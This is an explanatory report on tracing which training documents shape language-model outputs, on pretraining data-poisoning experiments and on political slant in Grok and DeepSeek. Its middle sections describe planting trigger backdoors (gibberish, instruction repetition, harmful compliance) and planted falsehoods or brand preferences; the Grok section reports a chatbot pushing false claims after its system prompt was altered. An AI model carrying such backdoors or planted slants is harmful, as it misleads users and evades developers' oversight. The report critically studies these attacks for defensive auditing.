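TrackStar makes the calculation affordable by simplifying it, as Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. It rests on the idea that a document probably influenced an answer if training on either text would push the model's weights in the same direction. The software divides each number in a gradient by its typical size, so that a few extreme weights don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient to about 65,000 numbers, tones down patterns that all the test questions share, and scales the result to a length of 1. The score is

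score(d, q) = G(d) · G(q)

where *G* is the processed gradient. It runs from −1 to 1.

Chang and colleagues applied an attribution method called TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus of 160 billion tokens. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after one additional training step. Many of those passages didn't state the fact, and some only reinforced the model's expectations about which names or kinds of answer were likely.

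TrackStar needs the model's weights and a set of candidate documents. It computes a gradient for each document, which is possible even for text written after the model was trained, so a high score doesn't show that a document was in the training data.

### Working back through the training run

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced in *MAGIC*, calculates the derivative exactly by retracing the training run. If *sₜ* is the state of the model and its training software after step *t*, then

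∂f/∂wᵢ = Σₜ (∂f/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂sₜ₊₁/∂wᵢ)

The first factor is how much a small change to the model at step *t* would alter the final result after all the remaining steps. The second is the direct effect of document *i* on the model at that step, which is zero unless the model read the document then. The software works backwards from the end of training, so it needs the order of the documents, the training settings and enough saved copies of the model to reconstruct every step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation required as comparable to that of training. Each calculation covers a single question but predicts the effect of removing any set of documents.

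Ilyas and Engstrom checked their predictions by removing random 1% portions of the data and retraining. For a model with about 2 billion weights, tuned on instruction examples, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Competing methods did no better than guessing.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Bergson*, a paper on free software that includes both methods. They tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked the predictions against 400 retrained models.

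| Method | What it needs | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE, which approximates the run in a few segments | Several saved copies of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, an approximate influence function | The finished model and the documents | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model and the documents | 0.18 |

TrackStar's low score is partly due to the compression that lets it handle huge corpora. TrackStar can suggest documents worth investigating, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing them.

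### The Wikipedia campaign

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. They had made 125 edits to 115 pages when Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied them in *Small edits, large models*. The paper discloses that Gnauck belongs to the group and Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. The edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so they are advocacy rather than disinformation, but measuring their effect poses the same problem.

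The first experiment used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers paired each of 36 animal-welfare sections with another section of the same article, such as the company's history or its store locations, to control for the article's popularity and general quality. They then ranked the 72 sections for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people.

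For the animal-welfare questions, the volunteers' sections made up 68.0% of the top five documents, compared with 50% by chance. For the other questions, they made up 51.7%, which is a little odd because one might expect sections about store locations to rank higher for questions like "How many stores does Supermarket D have?" (the paper hides the companies' names).

Brazilek and colleagues' experiment shows that TrackStar can often pick out sections on the right topic, which was already expected. It does not establish their conclusion that the model links the volunteers' content specifically to animal welfare. A model that had never trained on these sections would probably give much the same ranking, and so might plain keyword search, because a section on a supermarket's egg policy resembles a question about that policy.

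### A model tuned on 236 documents

MAGIC requires a record of the training run, and Meta has not published one for Llama, so Brazilek and colleagues did a small run of their own. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 sections from the volunteers' edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated this with five different document orders and asked which documents had most reduced the model's loss on each set of questions.

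In all five orders, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions were the volunteers' edits. For the other questions, the edits made up four to six of the top ten. The researchers also checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out five subsets of documents in each run, and the predicted ranking was perfect every time. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 10⁻²³, which can't be right for a ranking of five items because only 120 orders are possible. Ten perfect rankings in ten runs are still convincing evidence that the calculation worked.

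It is less clear what loss the paper calculated. The published example questions include "Restaurant F animal welfare" and "Supermarket E cage free eggs", and the paper describes no reference answers for them. The loss therefore apparently measured how well the model predicted the wording of the question. Text that often puts "animal welfare" near a restaurant's name would improve that prediction, whoever wrote it.

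The most influential sections mostly contained concrete, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to stop using battery-cage eggs and a charity's later criticism of its slow progress. Ratings and brief statements of a politician's position ranked lower. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) suggests caution in treating this ranking as writing advice for advocates. It tested models' reasoning about animal welfare instead of attributing it to documents, and found that moralised framing shifted a model more than concrete description did. The texts were different, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a text's influence on loss may be a poor guide to its influence on reasoning.

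### The 32% figure

In their final experiment, Brazilek and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the volunteers' 118 sections and another on the 118 random passages. They compared the two copies by perplexity, which Cheng and colleagues used to date training data. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely options.

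| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare sections | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Tuned on the volunteers' sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline improvement of 32% is relative to the copy tuned on random passages (8.4 versus 12.4). That tuning made the copy slightly worse at animal-welfare text, so the improvement over the original model is smaller, at 29%.

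The abstract describes this text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. The methods section describes no such split, only that the researchers tuned one model on each set and then measured how well each model predicted both sets. If so, the 32% partly reflects the model's improvement on passages it had just trained on, and tuning on almost any text would produce a similar gain. The model tuned on the random passages improved by about the same amount on those passages.

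### Whether the campaign "measurably shapes" models

The abstract concludes that a small editing campaign "measurably shapes how language models handle the topics those edits address". The experiments support only the narrower claim that tuning a small model directly on such sections makes it better at predicting similar text.

The researchers, rather than the campaign, put the text into both tuned models. The edits made up half of the tuning documents in one experiment and all of them in the other. The paper gives no dates for the edits, but at least one of the most influential sections was probably too recent for Llama's pretraining. Its references on battery-cage eggs have access dates in May 2025, after the stated cutoff of December 2023 for both Llama models.

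Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the influence is "already baked into the models people use today", because GPT-4, Claude and Gemini trained on Wikipedia. But a model trained on a copy of a page from before the volunteers edited it was trained on the older version. The researchers also estimate that an edit's effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model. They compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the roughly 1 trillion they assume for the small model's pretraining, and allow for developers repeating Wikipedia text about nine times. However, the effects they measured came from tuning on 236 documents, not from pretraining. The 118 sections made up half of those documents. If the sections average 300 tokens, they would be only about 2 in every 100 million tokens of the larger corpus, even with nine repetitions. The effect wouldn't necessarily shrink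 in proportion, but the study doesn't measure how much of it would survive.

Another of their arguments weakens the case that the campaign changed model behaviour. They point out that news reports, trade publications and press releases carry the same facts, which they say reinforces the edits. But a model might have learned those facts even if nobody had edited Wikipedia, so *p₀*, in the notation of the opening section, may be well above zero.

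The random control passages had nothing to do with animal welfare, so the experiments can't separate the volunteers' influence from that of any text on the subject. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using animal-welfare text by other writers as a control. They also considered using the pages as they stood before the edits, but rejected this because the overlap in content would have weakened the contrast. However, the difference between the old and edited pages is what the campaign added to Wikipedia, so it is the one worth measuring.

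They also state that they measured prediction and "not what a chatbot actually says in conversation". The other limitations they state are that the models are small and that the rankings of individual documents change with the training order. Brazilek had already helped develop a behavioural test, a set of 26 questions about the treatment of animals described in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Running it on the two tuned copies and the original Llama would have shown whether the difference in perplexity carried over to their answers.

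Wikipedia is a good place to look for a real effect because it keeps every version of every page with the time of each edit. A tester could ask models from before and after the edits about the 115 subjects, and about similar companies and politicians whose pages the volunteers left alone. This would be the same difference-in-differences comparison used for the nonsense phrase. The tester would have to allow for models that learned mostly from old copies of Wikipedia, as Cheng and colleagues found.

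### Reliability over longer training runs

The tuning run in the Wikipedia study took about 59 steps, since the model was tuned on 236 documents, four at a time. MAGIC works well at that length, but pretraining is much longer, and the evidence on how well it works there is discouraging.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of removing data and retraining. In a 30,518-step run of a model with 86 million weights, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the quantity produced finite scores, but their correlation with the retraining results was 0.17–0.22, which is close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps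 in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86–0.99.

Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual text blocks didn't carry over when they repeated the training with a different random seed or different settings. The correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns for whole categories of text, such as worked examples, did carry over. An auditor should therefore trust a claim that a model learned from a type of source more than a claim that it learned from a particular page.

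The usable run length also depends on how the model trains. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-weight model tuned on 130 million tokens, about 1,000 steps at their settings. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most important for knowledge of biological hazards raised the loss on a test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that also follow the training run but need less compute in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* Even their improved version reached correlations of only 0.28–0.67 on Llama 3.2 1B, and errors grew with the length of the remaining run and the size of each update.

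### Why outsiders can't apply it to ChatGPT

Every method in the table needs the model's weights to compute gradients, and the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep theirs private. Llama's weights are open, so an outsider can run TrackStar on documents they choose, but can't search the rest of the corpus for more influential ones. Quirke and colleagues note that when a developer publishes only the final version of a model, methods like MAGIC work only on tuning the researcher does afterwards.

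Developers could run TrackStar on their whole corpora, and so could outsiders working with fully open models such as OLMo. A page from the Pravda network and the TASS report it reproduces have nearly the same gradient, so TrackStar would give them nearly the same score. A developer would therefore have to score all the copies as a group, then check the estimate by retraining a smaller model without them.

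## Controlled poisoning experiments and what they make likely

Outsiders can't calculate how much a page influenced ChatGPT, but researchers who train their own models choose the training data. They can train one model on a corpus with planted text and another on the same corpus without it, and so measure both *p₁* and *p₀*. Writers on propaganda often cite these data-poisoning experiments. DFRLab, for instance, introduces its audit of Common Crawl by claiming that as few as 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of large and capable models. In the experiment behind that claim, the planted documents contained random gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

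### Planted text that outlasted post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison pretraining data and then test the finished chatbots, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it planted. They then post-trained the models, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and compared them with models trained without the planted text.

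The team tried four kinds of planted text. Three installed a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth kind needed no trigger and consisted of conversations in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison, such as HP over Epson printers, or stated a falsehood, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

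Three of the four effects survived post-training. Some poisoned models produced gibberish every time the prompt contained the trigger. The backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive.

The comparisons are the closest of the four to a propaganda campaign, because they can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues used 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts, and wrote 50 questions for each comparison, planting 40 and keeping 10 for the test. The finished models favoured the planted side more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. However, the researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared answers and did not count the models' own answers. They also wrote the planted text as chatbot conversations, which propaganda sites rarely publish.

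According to the abstract, "simple attacks" persist at a poison rate of only 0.001%, but the evidence for that figure comes only from the gibberish backdoor. The team lowered the rate only for that effect, which it considered the most potent, and never tested the comparisons below 0.1%. If the team poisoned one model with all 100 comparisons, though, the poison for each made up only about 0.001% of the corpus.

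### The 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, but developers normally train larger models on more. If poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus, an attacker would need far more planted text to affect a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the team trained them on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and the team ran every combination three times.

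Each planted document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger and ended with several hundred random tokens. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The result was much the same for both models, although the share of poisoned text differed by a factor of more than 20.

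The older experiment fits this reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.0001%, amounted to 100,000 tokens of planted text, and the gibberish effect became clear only at the next rate up, where the planted text came to 1 million tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the threshold lay between 100 documents (roughly 170,000 tokens) and 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples in two smaller experiments. In one, they resumed the pretraining of a Pythia model and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in the Llama experiment. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and how quickly depended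 on how the team had mixed in the poisoned text.

The researchers did not post-train the 72 models, so the experiment can't show whether the gibberish would have survived in a finished chatbot. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", a limit that most people who cite the number 250 leave out.

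### Whether the rule holds for opinions

Making a model prefer one company over another is a little closer to what a propagandist wants than making it produce gibberish. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences in models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, such as Boeing against Airbus, and gave each model one comparison at one of three poison rates. They tested the models on held-out questions before and after tuning them on clean instruction examples.

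Clean models chose the favoured company 51–57% of the time, so they showed almost no bias. The table below shows how many percentage points the planted text added. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and the approximate planted token counts in the third column are based on that ratio.

| Model (weights) | Poison rate | Planted tokens | Added before instruction tuning | Added after |
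|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

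Before instruction tuning, the effect follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than the poison rate. About 260,000 tokens added 9.5 points in the smallest model, and 280,000 added 11.1 points in a model eleven times its size, although the poison rates differed tenfold. Souly and colleagues' rule therefore seems to hold for a preference as well as for gibberish, at least when the model has no strong existing preference. Above a few million tokens, more planted text hardly increased the effect.

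Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the added preference, the 709-million model 4%, and the largest about 14%. At the lower rates, the largest model kept around 20%. These figures are imprecise because each comparison had only 20 test questions, and a remaining shift of two or three points could easily be chance.

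The format of the planted text also mattered. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels marking the text as questions and answers, which propaganda articles also lack, the largest model still gained 18.2 points in pretraining, but the effect after tuning was −0.3.

Zhang and colleagues found shifted preferences after two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, and apart from the backdoor for repeating instructions, they saw no clear pattern by size. The other team's results may therefore not mean that planted opinions would hardly affect a commercial chatbot, even though commercial models are far larger and go through much more post-training. The two teams used different post-training data and different amounts of planted text, and neither tested a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

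### What happens when other text disagrees

The gibberish experiments avoid the main difficulty a propagandist faces, which is competition from other documents in the corpus. The random trigger appears only in the planted documents, always followed by gibberish, so these documents all move the weights in the same direction and no other document counteracts them. A false story about American laboratories in Ukraine shares its vocabulary with news reports, government statements and fact-checks. The model also trains on those texts, and many contradict the story.

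Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured this competition directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on a corpus that contained only statements about 52 well-established facts, and they varied the share of statements that were false. The false statements gave plausible wrong answers, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
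|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives a result of over 55% for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but the models passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. With equal numbers of true and false statements, fewer than a third of answers changed. The models had learned these facts before the experiment began, which favoured the true answers.

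The percentages in the table are poison rates within the text about one fact, not across the whole corpus. The rate for each topic is a better guide than the whole-corpus rate to what a campaign might achieve, which supports the data-void argument. However, common, concrete facts changed more readily than specialised ones, which points the other way, and Churina and colleagues don't explain why.

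Their training was also much harsher than ordinary pretraining because, as in the Llama experiment on Chinese scripted news, the planted text came last, with nothing else mixed in. Late in training, some models that had to justify a false answer fell into repetitive loops, so part of the damage was probably general rather than specific to the planted claims. When questioned in Russian, which the planted text did not use, the models gave more unclear answers and fewer clearly false ones. A campaign's effect may therefore be weaker when users ask in a language it did not use.

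### Direct questions and other uses

Almost all these experiments test whether a model prefers a false answer when asked directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, checked whether this preference predicts anything else the model does. They continued training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and, for comparison, trained matching copies on true statements in the same positions.

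After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. In a guessing game, a fixed program then asked the models seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used the answers to pick one of eight cards. The program chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with the matching copies. A model can therefore prefer a falsehood on almost every direct question and still rarely act on it. The false training also caused other mistakes. With one model, accuracy in the game fell by 26 percentage points, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.

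The second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model on the posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. In the main test, the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

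They then gave each copy 12 requests for accounts of the fires, ten of which never mentioned arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from copies trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from copies trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to requests that didn't mention arson, so agreement with the questioner can't explain them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the claims appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of the 12 answers from the three copies trained on the false posts.

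Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that figure would have missed the other eight. In a further test, passages that combined the true number with the false wording, "24 arrests for arson", still produced the arrest claim in 58% of answers. Passages that mentioned charges instead of arrests never produced it, even when they gave the number as 183. Auditors of real campaigns should look for the false claim as well as its most recognisable detail.

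The neutral copies also show how much a missing control can distort a result. The researchers asked each copy how many people faced charges over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. Copies trained on the false posts were on the wrong side of these thresholds in 86 of 96 checks. Without a control, a tester might attribute all 86 errors to the posts, but copies that had never read them were wrong in 68, so the posts raised the error rate by at most about 19 percentage points.

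Later training on the truth did not reliably undo the effects of the false statements. In one version of the capitals experiment, the retrained models answered at least 96% of direct questions correctly, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, about the same as random guessing. Clean models that received the same extra training reached 88.4% in the game. This result comes from one model and three runs, and it did not recur when the original false statements had appeared alongside true ones.

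### How much planted text reaches a corpus

All these researchers put their text straight into the training data, but a campaign's text has to get past crawlers and filters first. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites would do so. To avoid disturbing real sites, they replaced comments in archived copies of pages, then ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, the training corpus of the OLMo 3 models.

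Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a Common Crawl release. The substituted comment survived the extraction of plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents survived the filters. The probability that text aimed at a random page reaches the corpus is the product of these figures:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Filtering had three successive steps. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of documents, an English-only filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality-score filter kept 47.1% of the documents still left.

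Graf and colleagues compare 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Someone would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The 3.4% also includes sites that require an account. In a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections let visitors post without an account, and counting only those would reduce 0.13% to roughly 0.03%.

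Planted text can also make up a smaller share of tokens than the share of pages it appears on. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words. If the surrounding page had 750 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would supply only about 0.006% of the words. That is well below the highest rate in the training experiment, 0.1% of tokens, but close to the middle one.

The filters responded mainly to the page around the comment. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted comments. The estimate therefore can't be applied directly to a propaganda site, where the message fills the whole page. It also comes from a single corpus, and commercial developers may filter differently.

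Some developers rewrite web pages before training, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages and checked what remained. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, but a claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. The 250-document result is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to teach a model a contested claim. The number could be too low, because nothing contradicts gibberish and so it is easier to teach, or too high, because rewriting removes gibberish much more often.

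### Pravda pages as a poison rate

The roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab counted can be turned into a poison rate and compared with these experiments. Set against a single crawl of about 2 billion pages, they come to

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%

This is an upper limit for the raw archive, since the pages may be spread over several crawls.

Alber and colleagues tested a similar rate in a Nature Medicine study, placing false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, corrupting 0.001% of the data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly.

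| Planted text | Source | Poison rate | Compared with 0.002% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, largest model | Souly and colleagues | 0.00016% | 12 times lower |
| Gibberish after a trigger, lowest rate with a clear effect | Zhang and colleagues | 0.001% | Half |
| Medical misinformation | NYU Langone | 0.001% | Half |
| Preference for a company | Graf and colleagues | 0.001–0.1% | Half to 50 times higher |
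| Biased and false comparisons | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% | 50 times higher |
| Bushfire posts | Tian and Rizoiu | 1.76% | 880 times higher |

The Pravda figure is within the range where researchers have found effects, so its small size is no reason to dismiss the network. But the experiments mostly measured tokens, and DFRLab counted pages. Converting the page rate to a token rate requires multiplying it by the ratio of a typical Pravda page's length to a typical corpus page's length. If those lengths were, hypothetically, 300 and 1,000 tokens, 0.002% of pages would be 0.0006% of tokens.

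Filtering could change the rate in either direction. Keeping only English pages removes much of the crawl but few pages from an English-language site. If about 40% of pages are English, as in Graf and colleagues' language check, the Pravda rate rises to about 0.005%. Blocking the network's domains reduces it to zero. If the other filters remove Pravda pages as often as average pages, the rate stays the same but the number of pages falls. For example, if 5% of pages pass the filters, 2,000 of the 40,000 Pravda pages remain.

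That number may matter more than the rate, given Souly and colleagues' results. Forty thousand pages is 160 times 250, but the 250 documents all taught the same association. Even if every archived page repeated one of the 207 false claims that NewsGuard has counted in the network's output, and the pages were spread evenly, each claim would have only about 193 pages before filtering and about ten afterwards. In reality many pages must be about other things, though a few stories may have far more copies than the rest.

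### What the experiments should change

Bayes' rule shows how much an experiment like this should change anyone's belief about a real campaign. Suppose a reader is considering the claim that a propaganda network changed a particular chatbot's answers with search switched off. All the probabilities here are invented. The reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the text entered the training corpus. If it did, there is a 20% chance that it was enough for the model to learn the story, and if the model learned it, a 30% chance that the effect survived post-training. The claim needs all of these to be true, so its probability is

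0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

The reader then learns that 250 documents installed a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. This bears only on the second probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the campaign's text was enough for the model to learn the story, and *E* the result of the experiment. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

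If *H* is true, the experiment would very probably succeed, so P(E | H) might be 0.9. But a rare trigger could easily work even if political stories need far more text, so P(E | not H) might be 0.5. The result is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.31

The second probability rises from 20% to 31%, which raises the probability of the whole claim from 3% to about 4.7%. Treating the experiment as proof amounts to setting P(E | not H) to zero, which would be right only if gibberish could never be planted unless propaganda could be too.

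Other experiments lower the estimate. If a reader reduces the chance that the poisoning survives post-training from 30% to 20% because of Graf and colleagues' results on instruction tuning, the probability of the claim is 0.5 × 0.31 × 0.2, or about 3.1%, almost the same as the initial estimate.

Evidence about the chatbot itself can change the estimate much more, because it can bear on the whole claim, whereas each laboratory result bears on one part. Suppose the reader learns that, with search off, the chatbot more often repeats stories that Common Crawl captured from the network than similar stories that the crawl missed. If this pattern is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability of the claim rises from 3.1% to about 39%.

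The starting figures should also differ from case to case, since developers filter differently and some topics have far less competing text than others.

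## Political slant in Grok, DeepSeek and other models: corpus, post-training or instruction

The poisoning experiments plant text and look for its effect, but someone who suspects manipulation of a real chatbot usually starts with an answer that favours a party or a government and has to work back to the cause. The slant may come from the pretraining text, the developer's post-training, or an instruction or filter that the operator added afterwards. One well-known slant in Grok almost certainly came from an instruction. The evidence on DeepSeek points mainly to post-training. Researchers still disagree about why many Western models score left of centre on political questionnaires.

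### Grok and the changed instruction

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours telling users about a supposed genocide of white South Africans. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the false statements were unrelated to users' questions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, two days later. IT-Online quotes the company as saying that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

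The circumstances support this explanation even without xAI's statement. A slant learned from the training corpus would appear when a question touched on the subject, not in unrelated conversations, and it wouldn't start and stop within a day. A manipulated web page would affect an answer only if a search had fetched it. An instruction affects every conversation at once and stops working as soon as someone deletes it.

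Outsiders can't check the rest of xAI's account. The company did not name the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The admission that the prompt had changed is credible because it was embarrassing. The claim that the change was unauthorized helps the company, and there is no independent evidence for it. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

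xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This makes later changes easier to spot, although readers still have to trust that the published text is what the servers use. A second controversy from the same week illustrates how much harder the problem is without a sudden change across all conversations. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the changed prompt was responsible. An odd answer to a question about the Holocaust could have come from the instructions, the tuning, the corpus or a web page.

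### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and users soon found that it avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square or gave the Chinese government's position on them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes filters on DeepSeek's servers from behaviour stored in the weights. In the company's app, a filter can block an answer regardless of what the model wrote. A downloaded copy of the weights runs without those filters and with whatever instructions the tester chooses, so any remaining slant must come from training.

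Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that the behaviour remains. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model about subjects censored in China, and removed any that OpenAI's or Meta's models treated as unsafe. They kept about 10,030 English prompts to which R1 responded with a refusal or a stock official statement. The filtering helps separate censorship from ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on the same subjects, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves, so an auditor using that set would have counted safety refusals as Chinese censorship.

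Only 2.7% of R1's responses to the final set were refusals. The rest were template-like statements favourable to China, and in both cases R1 skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers. The missing reasoning is strong evidence that the cause was post-training. Models learn to write out their reasoning at that stage, so R1 probably also learned then to skip it on certain subjects, and is unlikely to have learned this from Chinese newspapers in its training corpus.

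DeepSeek's V3 model responded the same way to only about 13% of the prompts, although the company built V3 and R1 from the same base model. Part of the difference comes from the test's design, because Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that had triggered the behaviour in R1. Even so, the two models should not differ this much if the pretraining corpus were the whole explanation.

The evidence across companies is broader but less direct. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese-made models and five made elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baichuan 60%, while no model made outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for the 30 least sensitive questions, so poor technology or general caution can't explain the difference.

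Pan and Xu also found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese-made and other models. They conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap between the two groups of models. This is probably right, but training on more Chinese text may also change a model's English answers, which weakens the test. Waight and colleagues saw some of this spillover when they trained Llama on Chinese scripted news.

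Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator checks how they respond to political questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before the rules, refused 10% of the time. This only suggests that the rules increased refusals, because it is a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the low rate. They describe their study as observational and do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

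Some of the wrong answers may have a different cause from the refusals. One Chinese-made model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A developer might train a model to avoid his name, but a model might also invent a biography because censors had removed most of what Chinese websites said about him. Pan and Xu count both refusals and wrong answers as censorship, but a researcher trying to locate the cause would need to separate them.

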